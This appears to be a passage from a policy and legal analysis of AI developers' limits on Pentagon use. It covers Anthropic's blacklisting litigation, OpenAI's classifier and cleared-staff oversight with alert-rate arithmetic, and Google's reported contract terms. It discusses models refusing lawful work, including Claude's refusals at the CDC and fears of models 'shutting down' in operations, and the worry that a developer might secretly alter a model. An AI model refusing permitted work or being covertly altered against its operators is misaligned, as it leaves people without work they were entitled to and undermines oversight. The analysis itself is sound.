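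Other parts of the factual case seem less well supported. Lin's order describes only one episode of refusals, at the CDC. The two courts also described the executive's question about an overseas operation differently. Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use there, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform, but Lin had found no evidence of what the executive meant.

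On the constitutional claims, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also held that the notice and the later chance to respond were fair. According to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, the majority treated the lack of an earlier hearing as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin had refused to assume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference to the designation in her case.

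Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing on 19 May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and found no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, which MeriTalk quotes, she argued that Congress had passed the 2018 law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

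The text partly supports each side. Congress must have meant something by replacing "adversary" with "any person". But every manufacturer arranges and controls the design of its own product. A truck maker that fits a speed limiter does so to deny the driver a function, so the majority's reading seems to cover the truck too. The main remaining limit is the written finding of necessity, and a court that defers to the secretary on national security will seldom overturn that finding.

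On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. According to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's debates described the threats it had in mind. Foretek reports that the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling keeps the rest of the government open to Anthropic.

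### The Pentagon's case against vendor oversight

The Pentagon's objection to vendor limits would hold even if all of Anthropic's limits were wise. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody elects a software company. If another company with quite different politics sold the military its best planning model and trained it not to help defend a particular ally, few of Anthropic's supporters would want the Pentagon to accept that because the company meant well. A rule that lets suppliers act on their consciences has to work for all of them. The appeals court majority made a similar point, writing that in "our Republic" the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

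On this view, the law already sets the limits. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February, according to WFMD, that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. A supplier's restriction that repeats the law would only add a second party interpreting it, while one that goes further would let a private company tighten a rule that Congress chose not to tighten.

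Another danger is that a model will refuse a task in combat. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. At the May hearing, he said that the model the military needs in three months will be totally different from today's, so good experience with one version is only a limited guide to the next. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system and then reserving control over lawful uses of it.

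Anthropic's supporters respond to the argument about democracy by saying that a supplier that declines to sell something has not vetoed it, because the government can buy it elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The supporters' argument was weaker in February, when Claude was the only model on the classified systems, than in September, when the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing it. Voters also can't hold the government accountable for actions they don't know about, and they're unlikely to hear about classified uses of AI.

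The argument from existing law assumes that the law covers the case, but Anthropic disputed that it covers mass surveillance. Parnell's assurance doesn't settle this, since he and Anthropic could easily mean different things by "mass surveillance."

Dropping Anthropic doesn't eliminate refusals, because every leading developer trains its models to decline some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A model that isn't reliable enough to run a weapon on its own can also fail in combat by hitting the wrong target, as Anthropic had warned. The Pentagon could ask suppliers to disclose what they have trained a model to refuse, and then test for those refusals.

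I think the Pentagon's case is a good reason not to buy Claude but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using it. The Pentagon argued that it couldn't use its ordinary purchasing powers to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor whose technology was part of another company's product. That is a real problem with integrators. But Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum never mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules already appear to have ways to handle risky subcontractors.

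### Whether enforcement makes a vendor a risk

The litigation seems to leave developers with a dilemma. The government may treat a developer that can enforce its restrictions as a supply chain risk, but a developer that can't enforce them has only the customer's promise to comply.

Katsas's remark that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training supports this. In California, one of Anthropic's best arguments was that it could not reach a deployed model. The two courts reached different results, but in both, a developer with less control had a stronger case.

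The holding is narrower, though. Section 4713 allows the government to exclude a supplier but doesn't require it to. Katsas described a fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing things "that the Department deems contractually authorized", so the concern arose from training combined with a disagreement about what the contract allowed. A refusal that both sides have agreed on doesn't raise that concern. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon leaves the company in charge of its own safety stack, and OpenAI has not been designated. The court also did not hold that a written restriction is a form of manipulation when it isn't backed by training.

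So the rulings allow the government to treat a supplier as a risk after the two sides fall out, but they don't establish that the ability to enforce a limit makes a supplier a risk. An agreement at the outset offers only modest protection, because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for a long time before it demanded new terms. Accepting those terms might not have protected Anthropic either. The government told Lin it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and she took this as a concession that accepting them would not have helped. Her reading is somewhat at odds with the D.C. Circuit's finding that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term.

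A developer that wanted only to monitor its customer's use of a system, not block it, could face a similar difficulty. Section 4713 also covers the risk that a person may "extract data" from a system to "surveil" its use. A hidden channel that sent usage records back to the developer would fit those words almost exactly. A channel the customer had agreed to should be much safer, but the majority's indifference to motive makes this uncertain, and no court has ruled on it.

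### Suing over a secret breach

Suppose a newspaper reports that an intelligence agency used an AI model to identify protesters from location data it had bought, and the developer's contract forbids that use. Could the developer sue?

Courts will not hear lawsuits over some secret contracts. William Lloyd's estate claimed that President Lincoln had hired him in 1861, at $200 a month, to travel behind Confederate lines and report on troops and forts. The government had paid only his expenses. In Totten v. United States (1876), the Supreme Court accepted that Lincoln could make such a contract but dismissed the claim for the wages. It reasoned that both men must have understood that they were to keep the arrangement secret, so a public lawsuit was itself a breach of it. The Court applied the same rule in Tenet v. Doe (2005), when two people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold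 War sued over a promise of lifelong support.

Totten would not usually block a suit by an AI developer, because the developer's relationship with the government is not secret. The Pentagon has named the companies on its classified networks in a press release. The rule could still bar a suit over an agreement with an intelligence agency that has never admitted to using the model, or over a secret annex to a public contract. Justice Stephen Field also wrote in Totten that public policy forbids any suit whose trial would inevitably disclose confidential matters. The government could quote that sentence in our example, though judges now handle most such cases under a different doctrine, the state secrets privilege.

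The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence when disclosing it would endanger national security. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court held that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and that a judge must then decide, if possible without reading the document, whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. If the claim succeeds, the case continues without the evidence. The report became public decades later and was mostly about poor maintenance, which shows that a judge who takes the government's word can protect it from embarrassment.

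General Dynamics v. United States (2011) is the closest precedent for an AI contract, because the contract's existence was public and only its technical details were secret. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for its carriers, at a fixed price of $4.8 billion. The work ran late and over budget. The Navy cancelled the contract in 1991, blamed the companies and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the government had failed to share what it already knew about building stealth aircraft. Testing that defence required examining some of the military's most secret programmes. After secrets came out during the exchange of evidence, the Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege.

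Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous court, held that if secrecy prevents a court from judging a plausible defence, the court should leave both sides where they stood on the day they sued, so the Navy could not recover its money and the companies could not recover damages. He reasoned that parties to a secret contract must have accepted the risk that no court could settle a dispute over performance. The two sides settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

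In our example the developer is making the claim, so it would have to prove the breach. A newspaper report might be enough to start a case. To win, the developer would need the prompts, the order behind them and the origin of the records, and the agency could claim the privilege over all of these. The developer would then probably lose under Reynolds alone. If the developer had enough evidence of its own, the agency might still answer that the people it tracked were foreign agents and that the proof was secret. General Dynamics concerned a contractor's defence against the government, but lower courts have also dismissed cases in which the privilege kept a defendant from presenting a valid defence.

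Leaving the parties where they stand is also worse for an AI developer than for an aircraft maker. The A-12 companies kept the money they had received. A developer would keep its fees too, but the agency would keep a working model and could go on using it as before. The rule also protects the developer, because the government might fail to recover money over a secret refusal if the developer's defence depended on classified facts.

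A developer that supplies an agency through an integrator faces a further obstacle. As a subcontractor, it generally has no contract with the government and so can't sue it for breach. The courts have been just as strict about challenges to how an agency buys. Percipient.ai, which makes image-recognition software, complained that an intelligence agency and its main contractor had not properly considered its product. In 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for government contracts, ruled seven to four that only actual or prospective bidders for the government's contract may bring such a challenge, according to *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc That Only "Actual Or Prospective Bidders Or Offerors" May Protest At COFC*.

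The developer could sue the integrator instead, if the integrator had promised to pass the restriction on. The government can then intervene and claim the privilege, as it did in Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan, in which five men sued a Boeing subsidiary for allegedly helping to arrange the CIA flights that took them to be tortured. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010 by six votes to five, without requiring the government to show that the claims were false.

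Even a developer that won its case might gain little. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most contract claims against the United States, can generally award only money, so the developer could not normally get an order telling the agency to stop. Damages for this kind of breach are also hard to calculate. One measure would be the extra fee for a licence without the restriction, but a developer that objects to surveillance would not have sold one.

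A lawsuit would have a better chance if the facts were already public. If the agency admitted the use and argued only that the contract permitted it, a judge could interpret the contract without relying on secret information. The same is true of most uses on unclassified networks. The litigation over Anthropic's designations could go as far as it did because the government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket in California. In General Dynamics, Scalia advised contractors to allow for the chance that a court could not enforce the contract by bargaining in advance over terms such as the timing and size of payments. An AI developer that cares about a restriction would also have to bargain for access to evidence.

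## OpenAI's agreement with cloud deployment, classifiers and cleared staff

On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day OpenAI wrote that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety stack, and that this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. It also promised to keep cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". Anthropic told a court that it had no comparable view of how the Pentagon used Claude.

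### The red lines and the contract

OpenAI set three red lines for the Pentagon's use of its models: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. The contract clauses it published are weaker because they allow the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and tie each limit to existing law or policy. For instance, they bar the model from taking over a high-stakes decision only if existing law or policy requires a human to approve it.

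The main policy behind the weapons clause is Directive 3000.09, which bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could arguably exercise that judgment by approving a weapon's mission in advance, so the clause may forbid much less than the red line suggests.

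The February clauses on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". An agency that buys phone location records from a data broker could argue that they are no longer private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the original wording left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrongly told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report describing the practice. It also cites the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchase of Americans' location data without a warrant, made with its lawyers' approval.

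On 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. One provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. The other records the department's understanding that this forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including with personal data the department has bought. Nobody had formally signed the wording when Axios reported it. The additions close much of the data broker gap. They also omit the word "mass", so on paper deliberately watching even one American is a breach, and a checker does not have to decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as mass surveillance.

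OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement. That assurance is not in the two published sentences. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept he did not believe the contract included it. Mulligan had told a colleague that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of the US Code that governs intelligence agencies. But Fortune (2026) reports that legal scholars question the distinction between that work and military operations. The February clauses regulate "intelligence activities", so the contract presumably covers some intelligence work. This may be work by the intelligence staffs of military commands, which are separate from agencies like the NSA.

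OpenAI says the agreement holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026 even if they change later. The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date on weapons testing, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who argued that the released language does not oblige the Pentagon to keep its current weapons policy, though he thought it did seem to bind the department to existing surveillance law.

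OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It mentions no lesser remedy, such as suspending one unit's access or bringing in an outside investigator. OpenAI would first have to find out about the breach through the cloud deployment, the classifiers or the cleared staff.

### The version The Intercept obtained

OpenAI told critics that government rules barred it from publishing the whole contract because the system was classified. In March, Tillipman had been unable to tell what kind of contract it was. In September, The Intercept reported on versions that the Pentagon had released in the site's freedom of information lawsuit. They show that the classified deployment is an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 prototype award, which GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* describes as an other transaction agreement. OpenAI, like Anthropic,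 therefore has only the remedies it negotiated.

Biddle found a clause in the 27 February amendment under which OpenAI engineers will work inside the military, including at combatant commands and in other "warfighting support settings", to help the government install and use the system. The Pentagon blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which might explain who sees the logs and alerts. OpenAI's claim of independent verification probably depends on that section more than on any other.

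The documents also led to a dispute about refusals. One version, numbered P00003, required work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had rejected the phrase in a draft and had "never agreed" to it.

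The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it doesn't rule out that the phrase was in an earlier signed version that was later replaced.

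Releasing the wrong file is an ordinary mistake, and OpenAI would have been reckless to deny it so flatly if a signed copy could turn up in the same lawsuit. But neither side had produced the correct version when The Intercept published its report. The 27 February amendment has the same "Mission Models" heading, and the Pentagon blacked out the text beneath it.

The phrase could also mean different things. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, takes it to mean "little or no safeguards". But a model's refusal rate also falls when it stops refusing legitimate work, which is what the CDC wanted from Claude. To know which meaning applies, an outsider would need a list of what the model must still refuse. The mix-up is a bad sign for verification, because even the government's lawyer needed days to say which text was not the contract.

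OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to the clauses since March. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applied a new set of principles to the existing Pentagon work and called the contract's three restrictions consistent with them. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the same three restrictions. Poulson points out that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's spending website, so a later amendment could exist without public knowledge.

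### What "intentionally" leaves out

Suppose an analyst gives the model a foreign arms dealer's messages and asks for a profile of everyone the dealer talks to. Forty of the contacts turn out to be Americans, and the model writes a paragraph on each. Intelligence agencies call gathering these Americans' messages incidental collection, meaning that the Americans were not the target, though the agency may have fully expected to collect their messages. The analyst might then ask for more about one of the forty by name. That looks like deliberate surveillance of an American, but the analyst can answer that the dealer is still the target.

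A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the qualifier was a "get out of jail free card". The article recalls that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, denied at a Senate hearing in March 2013 that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, adding, "Not wittingly." A few months later, documents from Edward Snowden showed that the NSA routinely did. Carson doubts that the Pentagon would even consider it "surveillance" to build dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. The published clauses do not define the word.

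There is a reasonable case for the qualifier. No military could promise that an American's name will never turn up in its foreign intelligence. Under similar wording in section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government may not "intentionally target" anyone it knows to be in the United States. Courts also often infer intent from conduct, but they can draw on orders, emails and testimony, whereas OpenAI's staff might have only the prompts and answers.

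Tillipman suggests narrowing the gap by defining domestic surveillance in the contract to include foreseeable by-products, or by requiring a set procedure whenever the system produces information about particular Americans. With either change, a checker could look for names and addresses in the output without having to work out the analyst's intent.

### A model in the cloud and a weapon in the field

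OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon needs to run its model on the device itself, or at the "edge". A drone that loses its radio link can't consult a model in a distant data centre, so it can keep using OpenAI's model only if it carries a copy. The argument is sound for this case, and OpenAI can check this safeguard better than its others because it should know whether it has supplied a version for use on a device.

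But a model can help choose a target without being on the weapon. A missile aimed at a building needs only coordinates, which a model in a data centre could work out from satellite pictures and intercepted calls hours before the launch. If software passed the coordinates on without a person making any decision, the cloud model would have picked the target. Transformer quotes a report in The Verge, based on a source who knew about the negotiations, that most decisions leading up to a strike involve first running powerful algorithms in the cloud.

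Anthropic also rejected OpenAI's distinction, according to a report in The Atlantic cited by Transformer. Drones can now work in networks that include cloud data centres, and the military will want to keep them connected because the best models run there. In drones of the kind used in Ukraine, a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer often already makes the split-second judgments, while the rest of the work happens in the cloud.

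Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined a team in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, where its models would translate spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy. Translating an order is very different from choosing a target, but the model would be one step away from a weapon, even though it would not run on the weapon itself.

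OpenAI's July principles state that using AI for targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the process require "heightened scrutiny". People need not approve each action if they have already made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* noted in February that Altman spoke of human "responsibility" for the use of force, whereas Anthropic wanted human "oversight", and that someone can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired.

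Cloud-only deployment therefore keeps OpenAI's model from running on the weapon itself but still allows its use in targeting. It also doesn't stop officers from approving whatever a dashboard shows them, because dashboards can run in the cloud. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, treats generals who trust their dashboards too much as a bigger danger than killer drones.

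Bloomberg Government notes that a system is easier to cut off in the cloud if something goes wrong. OpenAI has not explained whether it could do this itself or would have to ask the government. Running in the cloud also doesn't guarantee that the developer can see anything, as Anthropic found when Claude ran on a partner's platform. Who operates the monitoring software and who reads its output matter more than whether the system runs in the cloud.

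### What a classifier can infer

OpenAI's classifiers would check Pentagon users' prompts and block any that seemed to cross a red line, according to Kahn. The company may also fine-tune the models (train them further) so that they don't readily comply with such requests.

Developers usually train a classifier on examples that people or other models have labelled. The classifier scores each request, perhaps along with the attached documents and the answer, and software blocks or flags anything above a chosen threshold. Classifiers can be good at recognising what is in the text, such as the subject, the people it names and the kind of output the user wants. A good classifier should detect a request for a list of everyone at a march in Chicago, ranked by how much they criticise the government.

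A classifier does much worse when the breach depends on facts outside the text, such as the legal authority and the nationalities in the phone location example. The Verge's source similarly said that a classifier could not confirm that a person had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike. A classifier that can see a user's earlier requests has more evidence, since fifty questions about fifty protesters look different from one. But that history covers only the work that passes through OpenAI's models.

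OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. Tillipman asks which provision would take precedence if the stack blocked something that the "all lawful purposes" clause allowed. The Verge's source thought OpenAI's classifiers could not block an action the government had judged legal. Hegseth's view is fairly clear from a January 2026 strategy memo directing the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

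Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. So the safety stack may last only as long as OpenAI's models are better than a more obliging supplier's. A classifier that flagged requests without blocking them would annoy the Pentagon less but still help with verification.

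### A thousand alerts a day

OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates for the classifiers and no estimate of how many requests they would screen. As an illustration, suppose the system receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of which are breaches, and the classifier detects 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted requests. A million requests a day is plausible. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) puts the number of users of GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon platform, at 3 million, and one request a day from a third of them would reach that volume.

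- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%, or about one in 112

The classifier correctly clears 99.9% of permitted requests, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false because permitted requests outnumber breaches by about 100,000 to one. The daily number of alerts is therefore almost useless for detecting breaches. A day with no breaches would produce about 1,000 alerts and a day with ten would produce about 1,009, but chance could easily move the total by 30 in either direction.

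Someone therefore has to read the alerts. At five minutes each, 1,009 alerts would take 84 hours, or a full day's work for ten or eleven people every day, including weekends. In five minutes, a reviewer could dismiss a supply query that happened to mention Texas, but couldn't find out who ordered a search and what they did with the results.

Each reviewer must also have a clearance at the right level and a need to know for the work. The alerts could come from dozens of programmes with separate access lists, so there may be nobody who can read them all. The government, which is the customer, decides who has a need to know, so it has a say in who checks its work.

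A higher threshold would cut the workload but miss more breaches. If false alarms fell to 0.01% and detection to 60%, reviewers would get about 106 alerts a day, six of them real, but four breaches a day would be missed instead of one. Random checks would rarely find the missed breaches. In the original example, one missed breach a day is among roughly 999,000 requests that raised no alert. An auditor who read 1,000 of those each day, chosen at random, would expect to find a breach about once every 2.7 years.

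This calculation overstates the classifier's reliability in one respect, because it treats 90% as the chance of catching any breach. A classifier that misses one request will tend to miss every request of the same kind, so a whole programme might run for a year without raising an alert. On the other hand, a surveillance programme might send thousands of requests, and reviewers who grouped alerts by user or task could spot it much sooner than they would spot a single query.

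### Whom cleared staff may tell

The Intercept points out that the Pentagon has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, and OpenAI's engineers can watch only a tiny part of what they do. But an engineer might still come across a breach, such as a unit using the model to sort files on American protesters.

People with access to classified information sign a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312. They promise not to share what they learn with anyone who lacks a clearance or a need to know, and the duty continues after they leave the job. If they break the agreement, they can lose their clearance and their career, and may be committing a crime.

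The engineer therefore can't describe the files to an uncleared executive, even in private. A company cleared for classified work must have certain senior managers cleared, so OpenAI probably has someone the engineer could tell, provided that person also had a need to know. That person could not then explain the problem to uncleared board members. OpenAI might have to decide whether to end a large contract when most of the people deciding could not be told why.

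Telling the public would be worse for the engineer, because the Espionage Act has no exception for leaks that serve the public interest. The lawful outlets are Congress and the inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments. Standard Form 312 preserves existing rights to report wrongdoing to them, although the engineer must still follow the rules for handling classified information.

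Section 4701 of Title 10 is the main law protecting defence contractors' employees from reprisals for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. It covers reports to an inspector general, a member of Congress, a Pentagon official responsible for the contract, or a manager at the employee's company whose job is to deal with misconduct. An employee who suffers a reprisal can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general and, if the department doesn't provide relief, sue in federal court.

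Section 4701 may not protect the engineer well in this case. It covers reports of violations of law related to a contract, gross mismanagement or waste, abuses of authority, and serious dangers to public health or safety. If the Pentagon crosses one of OpenAI's red lines without breaking the law, the engineer may have nothing on that list to report. The section also refers to contracts and grants. An other transaction agreement is neither a standard procurement contract nor a grant, so an employer could argue that the section doesn't apply.

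Section 4701 also excludes disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies, so an engineer who reported that the NSA was using the model despite the Pentagon's assurance would lose the main legal protection. Section 3234 of Title 50 protects employees of intelligence agencies' contractors, but OpenAI may not count as such a contractor because its agreement is with a different part of the Pentagon. That law also leaves enforcement to the president.

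The engineer could also lose the clearance. Federal law forbids revoking one as a reprisal, but courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since the Supreme Court decided Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). The engineer might also question the watchdog's independence, because President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

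A complaint about intelligence work can stall on its way to Congress. Under a 1998 law, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible. The acting director of national intelligence held it back after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern, and Congress received it only after a public dispute.

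Even if a complaint gets through, OpenAI may never learn the result. If an inspector general confirmed the breach in a classified report, nobody could tell the company's decision-makers, so the company would have no grounds to terminate the agreement.

Cleared staff can do some good without telling anyone outside. An engineer could question the unit's lawyers on the spot or help a cleared safety researcher improve the classifier. Either step might stop the breach, though OpenAI's leadership and the public would not know about it.

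### OpenAI's replies to its critics

OpenAI's main reply is that its critics expect too much from contract language. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," Mulligan wrote in a question-and-answer session that Kahn describes. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thought that people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since any supplier depends to some extent on how the Pentagon interprets the terms. Anthropic's experience with stricter limits supports this. If OpenAI's staff can read the alerts, they have a better chance of noticing a breach, though OpenAI's limits are looser than Anthropic's.

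Altman defended the deal on democratic grounds, saying he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as if they had more power than the government. He conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed". Some of his staff were unconvinced. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the extra restrictions "window dressing" on a contract that allowed all lawful purposes.

OpenAI's replies about the contract's secrecy were less convincing. Mulligan promised to explain its terms more fully, then told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract. The Pentagon has now released parts of it, so secrecy rules can't be the reason OpenAI published so little.

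By July, OpenAI was describing its role more modestly. It writes in its principles that it "is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI", and offers to help regulators, auditors, courts and lawmakers do so. This is hard to reconcile with its February promise to verify the red lines independently, especially as OpenAI accepts in the same document that its visibility is limited. It also backs legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither the principles nor the accompanying post reports how many Pentagon requests OpenAI's staff have reviewed or whether they have found a breach.

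## Google's agreement and models run without the developer

Google signed an agreement on 27 April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. Two months earlier, OpenAI had promised to use its own software and staff to check the Pentagon's conduct. Google has not publicly made such a promise, and if press reports are right, it has agreed to loosen its safeguards when the Pentagon asks.

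### The reported terms

The Information, a technology news site, described the agreement the next day, citing one person familiar with the matter. Reuters summarised the account but could not verify it. The agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. In it, both sides describe domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as purposes that Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for". The same sentence also mentions target selection and ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". Another clause, quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

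The agreement's full text is not public, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* says its details are classified. Other sources support parts of The Information's account. In Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), a Pentagon official confirmed the deal and Google said it had amended its existing contract. A separate source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Google's public statement repeats the restriction almost word for word, including "should not". But the veto clause and the duty to adjust filters seem to come only from The Information's source. The quoted wording suggests that this person had seen the contract, though an accurate quotation can still omit a nearby clause that changes its effect.

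Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*, which also relied on The Information, reports that Google pushed for language prohibiting both uses during the negotiations. If both accounts are right, Google asked for a ban but accepted a statement of what should happen.

### "Should not" and "shall not"

Contracts normally use "shall" or "will" to create a duty and "should" to express a preference. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI therefore argued that "should not" "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", as Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports. The phrase "not intended for" adds little. A manufacturer can say that a screwdriver is not intended for opening paint tins without forbidding that use.

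Suppose an auditor proved that an agency had used Gemini to profile every resident of a city from purchased data. Under Google's reported wording, this would show that the Pentagon did something both sides had called undesirable, but probably not that it broke the contract. OpenAI's amended contract says "shall not" about domestic surveillance, so it contains a term the Pentagon could have broken, despite the dispute over "intentionally".

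Google's lawyers could reply that courts try to give every clause some effect, and that the sentence would be pointless if it bound nobody. But the agreement also permits use for any lawful purpose and denies Google a veto, and both terms weigh against that argument. Even if the sentence binds nobody, it may have some practical use, since a military lawyer who wanted to stop a project could cite it.

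The phrase "appropriate human oversight and control" leaves just as much open. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, told The Information that it doesn't necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The Pentagon's weapons directive doesn't necessarily require one either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, according to Axios, to give the operator at least a few seconds to think. An operator could easily wait five seconds without thinking, but a log could at least show whether the time had passed.

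The phrase is also ambiguous because it comes after both surveillance and weapons, so it may qualify both. On that reading, the Pentagon should avoid mass surveillance of Americans only when nobody suitable is overseeing it. Google's public statement has the same word order.

The veto clause covers only lawful decisions and does not address what information Google receives, so Google could have accepted it and still asked for a monthly summary of how the Pentagon was using Gemini. No public account of the deal mentions such a summary.

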